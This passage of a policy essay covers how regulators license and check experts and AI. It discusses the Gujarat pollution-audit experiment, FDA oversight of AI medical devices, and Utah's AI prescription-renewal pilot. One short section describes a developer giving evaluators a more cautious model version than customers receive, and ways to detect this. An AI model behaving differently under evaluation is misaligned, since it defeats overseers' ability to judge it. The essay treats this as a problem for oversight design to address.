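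Vaheesan and Pasquale, in *The Politics of Professionalism*, defend licensing more broadly. They argue that the campaign against it has little empirical support, because studies of how licenses affect wages rarely account convincingly for the value of the required education. This is a fair criticism of studies that measure only pay, but it is less persuasive against the studies of dentists and home repair, which looked for better results and found none.

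Allensworth responds to the argument from expertise by saying that board members are experts in their profession, not in regulation. A dentist can judge whether a whitening gel might damage teeth, but deciding whether that risk justifies banning every competitor also requires knowing what customers would pay or do without, which dentists have no special training in. The Court's approach lets a state use both kinds of knowledge. Dentists can still write the exam and explain the dangers, as long as someone with nothing to gain has the final say. That supervisor must understand the advice well enough to reject it, which is difficult in a highly technical field.

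### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by checking outputs instead of relying on a license, but somebody still has to choose and pay the people who check. The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of many highly polluting industrial plants since 1996. Each plant chooses and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air emissions, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

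Members of each four-person audit team needed degrees in relevant subjects, and the regulator recertified the team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements and making up the results.

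Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. At random, they put 233 of the plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

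1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

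A 20 percent chance of a repeat visit becomes a greater threat as an auditor invents more results. If each visit has an independent 20 percent chance, an auditor who invents the results of ten visits has an 89 percent chance that someone will recheck at least one of them.

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges make surprise visits to some plants still under it. At those plants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings were falsely below the legal limit. Many were only just below it, perhaps because a reading just under the limit attracts less attention than a very low one. Under the new rules, the share of these false readings was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of 80 percent.

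Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and comparing each firm's readings with its own still showed a gain in honesty under the new rules. The firms had the same credentials in both cases and clearly knew how to measure pollution, but they reported it more truthfully when the plant was not their customer and someone might check their work. An exam for auditors would have missed this problem because it could test only their skill.

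Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so an honest report exposed them to the most severe punishment. The audits probably worked because bad results could lead to serious penalties, just as Washington's teacher ratings improved teaching once the district began dismissing people.

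Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with surprise checks. Without the checks, auditors could take both a higher fee and a bribe. An auditor assigned at random still could not do the work for a fee below its cost.

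The experiment lasted only two years. The new fee was nearly twice the old average, so a permanent system would need a steady source of money. The results may not apply to other industries, but the conflict of interest is common. Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, and bond issuers usually pay for their credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies had more business at stake.

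### Choosing and paying AI evaluators

An AI developer that hires an outside evaluator is in much the same position as a plant under Gujarat's old rules. If it can choose among several evaluators, each has a reason to be known as easy to work with. Refusing payment would not completely solve this, because only the developer can let evaluators use a model before its release. After a harsh report, it could deny them early access to the next one.

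The dispute over who should run the safety tests in the Senate's draft bill is therefore about more than technical skill. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had circulated a different draft in Congress, under which evaluators would need no license. Judging by Gujarat, a license would not make evaluators honest, and it could keep new ones out of a field with few experts. But a regulator can revoke a license, and auditors in Gujarat may have become more careful partly because they had more to lose. Without licenses, the law would need another penalty for false reports, such as a ban from future evaluations, and it would matter even more who chose the evaluators and who paid them.

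A regulator could copy much of the Gujarat system. Developers would pay into a common fund. The regulator would pay evaluators from this fund and assign them to models at random. A second team would repeat some of the tests. The regulator could also keep some of the tests secret so that developers couldn't prepare a model for them.

AI tests would be harder to repeat than the pollution tests in Gujarat, where both teams measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. A second team can repeat an AI test that way if it is a fixed set of medical questions, for example. But an evaluator may also spend days looking for a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, and an equally honest colleague may fail to find it. If their pay depended on agreeing, the evaluator who found the danger would lose money. It would be better to reward evaluators for faults that a second team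 can reproduce, since confirming a fault is usually much easier than discovering it.

The developer might also behave differently during the test. Plants in the experiment knew the date of each audit in advance and could have run their equipment more cleanly that day. An AI developer could give evaluators a more cautious version of its model than customers would get. A regulator could catch this after release by buying access as an ordinary customer and repeating the tests. Before release, the regulator would have to inspect the developer's systems or rely on what the developer tells it.

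### Whether approval favors large developers

Even an honest evaluation could protect established companies if it costs too much. Lyons (2026) makes this argument in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, in response to reports that the Trump administration might require government approval of new AI models. He writes that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than startups can, so a license would reduce the number of competitors. It would also make the remaining products more alike, because they would all have to meet the same requirements. He says economists were less surprised than most people when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, though he does not doubt that Altman's safety concerns are sincere.

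The argument is strongest if every developer pays the same amount. Suppose approval costs $10 million per model. That adds 1 percent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to develop, but it doubles the cost of one that took $10 million. The usual reply is that approval should be required only above some threshold of capability, as Altman himself suggested in his testimony. Most startups would then pay nothing, and a company that could afford to build a model above the threshold could probably afford the tests.

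A threshold does not shorten reviews, though. Months of waiting put the Tennessee programmer out of business, and a long review hurts a startup with one product and little cash more than it hurts a company with ten products. To avoid favoring large companies, an approval system would need deadlines for the regulator as well as an exemption for small models.

Lyons would rather rely on developers' reputations and on lawsuits. His main example is Anthropic's model Mythos. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public for the time being, though no law required this, after the company's own tests showed that the model could find and exploit security flaws across the digital economy. Anthropic gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so they could improve their defenses.

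The Mythos case shows that a developer can find a serious danger in its own product and act on it, but not how often developers do so, because a company that kept quiet about a similar danger would not have become an example. The plants in Gujarat also had reputations to protect, yet many of the readings from auditors they had hired were false. Lawsuits can punish a company that hides a danger, but only after someone has been harmed and can prove the cause. Large companies had an advantage in the Mythos case even without licensing, since Anthropic chose who received the model first.

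The way a regulator pays for evaluations could reduce both problems. If developers paid into the common fund in proportion to their revenue, a startup would owe little for its tests, and no developer would be its evaluator's customer.

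## AI medical devices: cleared once, then used for years

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined more AI products before sale than most regulators. It authorized its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995, and its public list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About three-quarters of them were for radiology. Some of these products check scans for signs of a brain bleed and alert a radiologist to urgent cases. Hospitals may use a device for years after the FDA clears it, so recalls and incident reports give some idea of how well the original decision holds up.

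### Clearance by comparison

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle class and reach the market through a process called 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance test results to a device already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take a route called De Novo. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

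A 510(k) clearance does not require the manufacturer to test the product on new patients. Some manufacturers run the software on old scans instead, and others report no clinical validation at all. The older device used for comparison may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that this lets gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next. If nobody checked whether the first device in a chain helped patients, a later device's similarity to it does not show that the later one helps them.

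The FDA can, however, ask for results on the specific task, which medical boards do not do. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) suggests that state medical boards, rather than the FDA, might one day license general-purpose AI for single tasks. But it also cites studies in which ophthalmologists detected only 30 to 40 percent of cases of diabetic eye disease by the strictest standard. The FDA expects software that makes this diagnosis by itself to detect more than 80 percent. Abràmoff has an interest in the comparison because he founded a company that sells such software, but no state tests ophthalmologists this way before licensing them.

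### Early recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records as of November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3 percent, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 109 concerned wrong diagnoses or measurements, and 44 concerned devices that stopped working or worked too slowly. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards. The FDA also counts corrections such as software fixes as recalls, so a recalled device may stay in use.

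About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall, which may inflate that share. But Lee and colleagues also allowed for how long each device had been on the market, and estimated that 3.4 percent of devices had a first recall in their first year, 3.1 percent in the next two years combined, and 1.7 percent in the two years after that. The yearly rate roughly halved from each period to the next. This looks more like faults that the original review missed than like slow deterioration, although hospitals may also watch new products more closely.

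Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 4.7. A newer study makes this result look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled, after a median of 458 days. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one, but the gap shrank when the researchers accounted for other differences between devices. For a typical radiology device, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9 percent without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one, and the margins of error overlap almost completely.

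Hardware made a larger difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with hardware, but 2.1 percent of software-only devices. An AI-equipped scanner can be recalled for an electrical fault unrelated to its AI. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their result may partly reflect which devices had it. Hardware may also help explain why publicly traded companies, which probably make most of the large machines, accounted for 53 percent of the devices but 92 percent of the recalls. Clinical studies may well catch faults before release, but the recall data cannot show how many.

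*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had recalled 5.8 percent of AI devices, a lower rate than for other 510(k) devices. The lower rate is reassuring only if someone would notice when the AI was wrong.

### Wrong answers that nobody reports

The FDA's main output check is a database of incident reports. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 823 AI devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. More than 98 percent of the reports were about fewer than five devices.

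Two products dominated the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood sugar monitor with 275 reports. They are not necessarily the worst, since their manufacturers may report problems more diligently. The database also does not record how often people use each device, so 20 reports could mean one failure per hundred uses or one per million. Many reports about the monitor described mistakes by users, such as using expired test strips. A system that lets clinicians monitor patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

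None of the reports gave the location of the event, so researchers can't use them to find out whether a device does worse in one kind of hospital than in another. Seventy-three percent did not indicate whether a health professional had reported the event. Two reports recorded a death, but neither description indicated that the device had caused it.

Better forms would not solve the main problem, which is that many AI faults cannot be detected from a single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that estimates an 80 percent chance that a patient has a disease. If the patient is healthy, the estimate may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the software gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, when about 80 should, it is badly wrong. A doctor who saw only one or two of those patients would have had no malfunction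 to report.

A missed finding can be just as hard to notice. RSNA, a society of radiologists, warned the FDA that failures of radiology AI may be silent. If software fails to flag a brain bleed, the scan waits in the ordinary queue, and the delay looks like any other. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it without reporting the problem.

### How performance drifts

A device's accuracy at clearance is an average over the patients in the manufacturer's test. Suppose software detects 95 percent of cases in patients under 60 and 75 percent in older patients. If 80 percent of the cases in the test were in younger patients, the manufacturer would measure a detection rate of 91 percent (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75). In a hospital where only 30 percent of the cases are in younger patients, the same software would detect 81 percent. Statisticians call such a change in the mix of patients *covariate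 shift*.

New equipment can also change what the software receives. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on clinical AI, describes a study in which false alarms varied with the scanner's manufacturer. Other studies in the review traced unstable performance to new laboratory tests and to changes in how a hospital routed images to the software.

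A change in medical practice can change what an input means, which is a form of *concept drift*. Suppose doctors used to order a certain blood test only for patients who seemed very ill. Software could learn to treat the order itself as a warning sign. If the hospital then starts giving everyone the test on admission, the software will raise alarms about people who are not very ill.

A correct warning can also look like a false alarm in the records, because it may lead doctors to treat the patient in time to prevent the predicted illness. A developer who retrained the software on those records could teach it to stop warning about patients who need help.

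A software update changes the system itself, and a version that is better on average can be worse for a particular group. Measures of overall accuracy may also miss other kinds of drift. In one study that El Arab and colleagues reviewed, software still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but the probabilities it gave had become less accurate. Drift is not inevitable, since in another study in the review, a model's performance stayed stable while its clinical setting changed.

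A warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed worse in a hospital than its developer, the hospital records software company Epic, had reported. Epic gave the system's AUC as 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

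About 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the system raised an alert in about 180 of the 1,000 stays. Only 22 of those 180 stays involved sepsis, so the system missed the other 44 sepsis cases.

Some of this gap probably arose because the two tests defined sepsis differently, not because the system's performance deteriorated. The hospital did encounter drift in April 2020, when the pandemic changed its mix of patients and caused so many spurious alerts that the hospital turned the system off (Finlayson and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2021).

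The FDA had not cleared Epic's system, so the case is not evidence that an FDA review failed. In 2022 Epic revised the system and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it, so the 2021 figures do not describe the newer version. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but a regulator would then have a slightly different model to approve at each hospital.

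### Changes approved in advance

The FDA's rules are designed for devices that stay largely the same after clearance, and a manufacturer making a significant change generally has to file again. This suits a hip implant better than software. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative for AI, the *predetermined change control plan*, and Congress authorized such plans in 2022. In its original application, the manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

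The 2019 proposal gave the example of imaginary software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the software does not miss more real emergencies. If a new version passes the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can release it without returning to the FDA. If the manufacturer discovers that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to advertise this, it has to return to the FDA, because the plan did not include that claim.

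Under these update plans, the manufacturer tests each new version itself, so it has an even more direct conflict of interest than Gujarat's pollution auditors had. The plans also do not prevent drift caused by changes at the hospital, such as a new scanner. In August 2025 the FDA published final guidance on what a plan for an AI device should contain, but its recommendations are not binding.

In October 2025 the radiology company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to go further and exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Carey explains in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, instead of the FDA reviewing a device before release, manufacturers would have decided for themselves what monitoring it needed afterward.

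The FDA refused in April 2026, arguing that a company's clearance for one product did not show that it would develop the next one properly. For one type of product, the agency had put every submission over several years on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those manufacturers already had authorization for similar software. The FDA was defending its own role, but this is fairly strong evidence against treating a first clearance as a license for the company.

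The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists readily notice changes that make the software less safe or effective. A doctor reading a mammogram often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The agency suggested change control plans as another way to achieve some of the petition's aims.

Harrison.ai responded in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that it had never wanted to reduce safeguards, and that American patients lose out when innovations reach other countries first. According to an FDA record, the agency took about three months to clear one of the company's triage products in the winter of 2025–26. That is a short wait for a product hospitals may use for years, but the delays add up for a company that has to file again for each new capability.

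The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent updates to its guidance on wellness products and clinical decision support as somewhat deregulatory. By law, software that advises a doctor is not a medical device if it meets certain conditions, including that the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. Such software needs no clearance and is exempt from the reporting rules for devices, so a narrower definition of a device removes an output check as well as the entry check.

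### Monitoring in hospitals

To detect drift, someone has to compare the software's answers with what later happened to the patients, and hospitals hold most of the records needed. El Arab and colleagues searched four research databases, up to February 2026, for studies of how clinical AI performs after development. They screened 628 records and kept 18 studies, only a few of which monitored software in live use. Most of the 18 came from high-income countries, and many concerned radiology. One found that hospitals differed substantially in how they evaluated and monitored their AI. The review did not systematically search for hospitals' internal reports, so more hospitals may monitor their software than publish the results.

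The published examples show monitoring can take a lot of work. In one program, specialists reviewed cases a second time, and staff tracked patients who came back and investigated the causes of errors. This work uses some of the specialists' time that the AI might otherwise save. Other hospitals ran silent trials, in which the software assessed current patients but doctors did not see its answers. One model did much worse in its first silent trial than in earlier tests, and the hospital learned this before the model could affect patients' care.

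The FDA is still deciding how to monitor AI devices' performance nationally. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure their performance in real use. Congress later ordered the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices after release. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI that describes a possible premarket competency test, loosely modeled on how physicians train and qualify, followed by monitoring in proportion to risk. The agency did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device as of June, so it could still set these rules before many such products reach patients. AI guidance was among its priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

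The most concrete step so far is a contract with ECRI, a health care safety nonprofit, to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on December 3. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part but had given no timetable, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI had also begun receiving reports of AI problems through its existing network for reporting device faults.

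Schabacker advised hospitals to decide, before they start using a device, who has the authority to take it offline. He also doubted that a doctor's brief glance at each result offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often doctors catch serious errors. The hospitals that volunteer to help ECRI will probably already have staff for this kind of work, so a method that suits them may be too demanding for the hospitals that monitor least.

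## AI that renews prescriptions: a license granted in stages

The FDA's device rules work best for software with one narrow task, such as flagging a brain bleed on a scan. A chatbot that interviews patients and decides whether they should stay on a drug does work that the law otherwise reserves for clinicians. Some physicians therefore want to license such systems much as states license doctors, with an exam followed by supervised practice. Utah is trying part of this idea. Since January 2026, an AI system there has handled requests to renew prescriptions, and the state plans to reduce physicians' review as the system builds a record.

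### Exams and residencies for software

Bressman and colleagues proposed in November 2025 that an AI system first pass a national test of specific skills, according to Penn LDI. It would then work under supervision in selected health systems, much as a doctor does in residency. Its license would specify which tasks it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. A hospital could restrict it further or switch it off. The developer would retest the system every year with updated tests, and a licensing board could put it on probation, demand a patch or revoke its license.

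Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a similar proposal in April 2026, in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, for systems that act with little or no supervision. Bergman explained to Penn LDI how it might work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians:

1. The system scores at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the USMLE, and passes any relevant specialty exams at the same level.
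2. It works in the clinic under supervision, and clinicians review its cases until it has performed adequately with a set number of patients.
3. It receives a license for defined tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. The license expires after one or two years unless the regulator renews it, and monitoring continues throughout.

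This is stricter than a physician's license, which covers every clinic in the state and generally renews without a new exam. Bergman has good reason to want a trial in each setting, since Epic's sepsis system did much worse at the University of Michigan than its developer had reported. But the clinics that most need the help have the fewest clinicians to supervise a trial. Bergman also argues that AI can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians if it only assists the ones who remain. His plan therefore requires regulators to reduce supervision eventually and to know when that is safe.

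### What an exam predicts for medical AI

The exam is the least convincing of the four steps. Physicians' USMLE scores predict patient deaths to some extent, but an AI system can match the median human score without a physician's general ability or training, and it may have seen many similar questions in its training data.

A trial by University of Oxford researchers, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, found that AI models identified medical conditions far more often on their own than people did when using them. About 1,300 members of the British public read descriptions of medical problems, then had to say what the condition might be and where to seek care. When given the same descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the models did so in only about a third, no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else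 they normally would. Some participants left out important details when they consulted the models, and others overlooked a correct suggestion.

The models dated from 2024 and were much weaker than those of late 2026. A newer model might ask better follow-up questions and help people more. But the researchers also found that the models' scores on exam-style questions poorly predicted how well people did when using the models, and a higher score alone would not solve that problem.

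Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science* is better evidence of what recent systems can do. Its AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI made the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. Choosing what to ask is much closer to a doctor's work than answering multiple-choice questions, although simulated patients, unlike real ones, don't forget which pills they take.

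Doctronic, the company in Utah's pilot, offered the state a study comparing its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits with real patients. The AI and the clinicians agreed on the leading diagnosis in 81 percent of cases and on treatment in 99.2 percent. Treatment can match when the diagnosis doesn't, because several minor illnesses call for the same advice. The company's founders were among the study's authors. Urgent care is also a different job from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner for another three months, so finding out how well the AI handles renewals requires observing it as it does them.

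### Utah's three phases

Utah's legislature created an AI policy office in 2024 and let it waive state rules temporarily for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025, the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, which the state published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The agreement lets the company's AI renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

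This agreement is in effect a license, even though the state insists that such agreements do not license AI companies to practice medicine. It permits a named company to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Bressman made much the same point in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). But the agreement is a weak license, because it lasts 12 months unless the state extends it, covers a single product, and allows the state to end it at any time for any reason.

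A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her medicine. The AI compares the label with a national pharmacy database. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, and whether her health has changed. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal, and if they are complicated or contradictory, it refers her to a physician. She or her pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

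Physicians' review of the AI's decisions shrinks in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals to the pharmacy itself, and physicians review every decision afterward.
3. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The first phase covered 250 patients and about 190 drugs. If each patient renewed one drug, the average drug would come up only once or twice, and a rare one might not come up at all. The state later changed this rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office still has to approve the move. The new rule is a clear improvement, although a common drug can still account for most of the prescriptions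 in its group.

The third phase has a similar weakness, because it requires physicians to review a percentage of renewals instead of a set number. Suppose an update causes a dangerous mistake in one of every 200 renewals. If the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and physicians review 10 percent of them, they have about a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake that month. If they review 5 percent, the chance is 22 percent. At 20,000 renewals a month, physicians reviewing the same percentages would almost certainly find the mistake, but it would affect about 100 patients each month. Requiring a minimum number of reviews would help while the service is small.

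Regular updates are expected under the agreement, but nothing in the three phases requires an updated system to return to the first phase. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, calls this kind of problem "scope creep," according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Once a health system or state has accepted a tool, its developer may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it got at the start.

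### What the agreement rates mean

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the rest to a physician. When it recommended renewal, the first physician to review the case agreed 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually thought the renewal was appropriate, so at least one physician agreed with the AI in 97 percent of the cases where it recommended renewal.

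For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | about 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | about 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | about 22 |
| AI referred the case, physician thought this was right | about 193 |
| AI referred the case, physician thought this was too cautious | about 87 |

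Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) calls the results "very reasonable." They are encouraging in one respect, because the AI did not approve every renewal, and physicians agreed with 69 percent of its decisions not to approve.

The method behind the 97 percent figure was more lenient than it looks, however. Only the questioned renewals got a second review, which could raise the rate but not lower it. If two physicians each questioned 9 percent of renewals at random, 99 percent of the renewals would be accepted by at least one physician, but only 83 percent by both.

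The physicians' doubts were probably not random, though. If they had been, the second physician would have accepted about 91 percent of the questioned renewals, but accepted only about two-thirds. Some of those patients probably needed a lab test or another question before the renewal.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, states that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This would be a useful standard, since no system can agree with everyone when doctors differ. To measure it properly, two physicians would have to independently review the same random sample of cases. But the published figures include second reviews only for cases that a first physician had already questioned.

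Agreement also doesn't prove that the AI's decisions were accurate, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information that the AI had collected. If the AI's questions miss a patient's new kidney problem, a physician reading the transcript may approve the drug too. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged that the pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has picked up, but not her lab results, diagnoses or hospital stays. A drug can still look active there after a specialist has told her to stop taking it.

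Doctronic's *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* states that the reviewers worked for the company. They may have been honest, but their employer needs high agreement rates to advance to the next phase. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when the plants they audited did not choose or pay them. Even an independent physician who has just approved fifty sensible renewals may read the next one less carefully. A stronger test would have outside physicians decide a random sample of cases from the patients' full medical records, without seeing the AI's recommendation.

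A small sample can also miss rare harms, however good the reviewers are. If physicians find no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 80, at 95 percent confidence. After 1,250 cases with no serious errors, it could still be about one in 400. Either error rate could be unacceptable for a drug that prevents strokes.

About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk as at most "minor-to-moderate" in cases where its AI and physicians disagreed. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. These findings are mildly reassuring, though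 a patient whose drug slowly stops working may not know there is anything to report.

The excess caution is easier to measure than the harm, so the company has a clear incentive to make the system less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would save some patients an unnecessary appointment. But physicians thought most of the referrals were right, and a looser setting could also approve some of those cases. The earlier agreement rates would then apply to a more cautious system than the one patients were using.

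### The medical board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the program only after it launched. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the program immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and decide whether the dose is still right. Without this review, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

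The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal in advance, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

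The board compared the AI with renewals as they should be, while the AI office's memo compared it with how they often work in practice, with a covering clinician approving a queue of requests after only a brief look at each patient's recent history. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without a doctor's approval. If clinicians review ordinary renewals that briefly, the AI's interview could be an improvement. But the published results don't compare the AI's mistakes with those in ordinary renewals, so they can't settle the argument.

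Agreement rates also don't measure how much the AI helps patients. The office's memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicine as prescribed, but easier renewals would prevent only some of those deaths. The state acknowledged early in the pilot that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a visit, where they may notice other health problems. AI renewals could reduce those visits, a drawback that agreement rates would not reflect.

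The office did not accept the board's demand, but it accepted some of the board members' medical arguments. In the May memo, it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and adding safeguards for blood thinners. The AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding and planned surgery before each refill. Patients would need to see a physician after about 90 days, then twice a year, and have current lab results on file. The state has since removed flecainide and a headache medicine containing butalbital.

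These changes weaken another of the memo's arguments. The office decided against requiring access to patients' medical records, partly because the list already left out drugs that need routine lab monitoring. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and ask those who decline why. But in the same memo, the office calls for lab results for blood thinners and a common diuretic, so records matter a good deal for at least those drugs. Still, requiring records could exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate and may need the service most.

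The board's members had an interest in protecting physicians' work, but they recognized risks missing from the original plan. The state used their expertise while keeping the final decision, and it set up a joint working group with the board to review later proposals. Setting up the group before the launch would have been better.

The memo also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed that neither limit apply to renewals. It now tells the public that companies in these pilots may not broadly disclaim liability, and that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription. However, in Doctronic's original agreement, the state promised not to discipline that physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals,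 as long as she had no direct contact with the patient. This largely removes the threat of losing a medical license over these renewals, though patients can still sue and the state can end the agreement.

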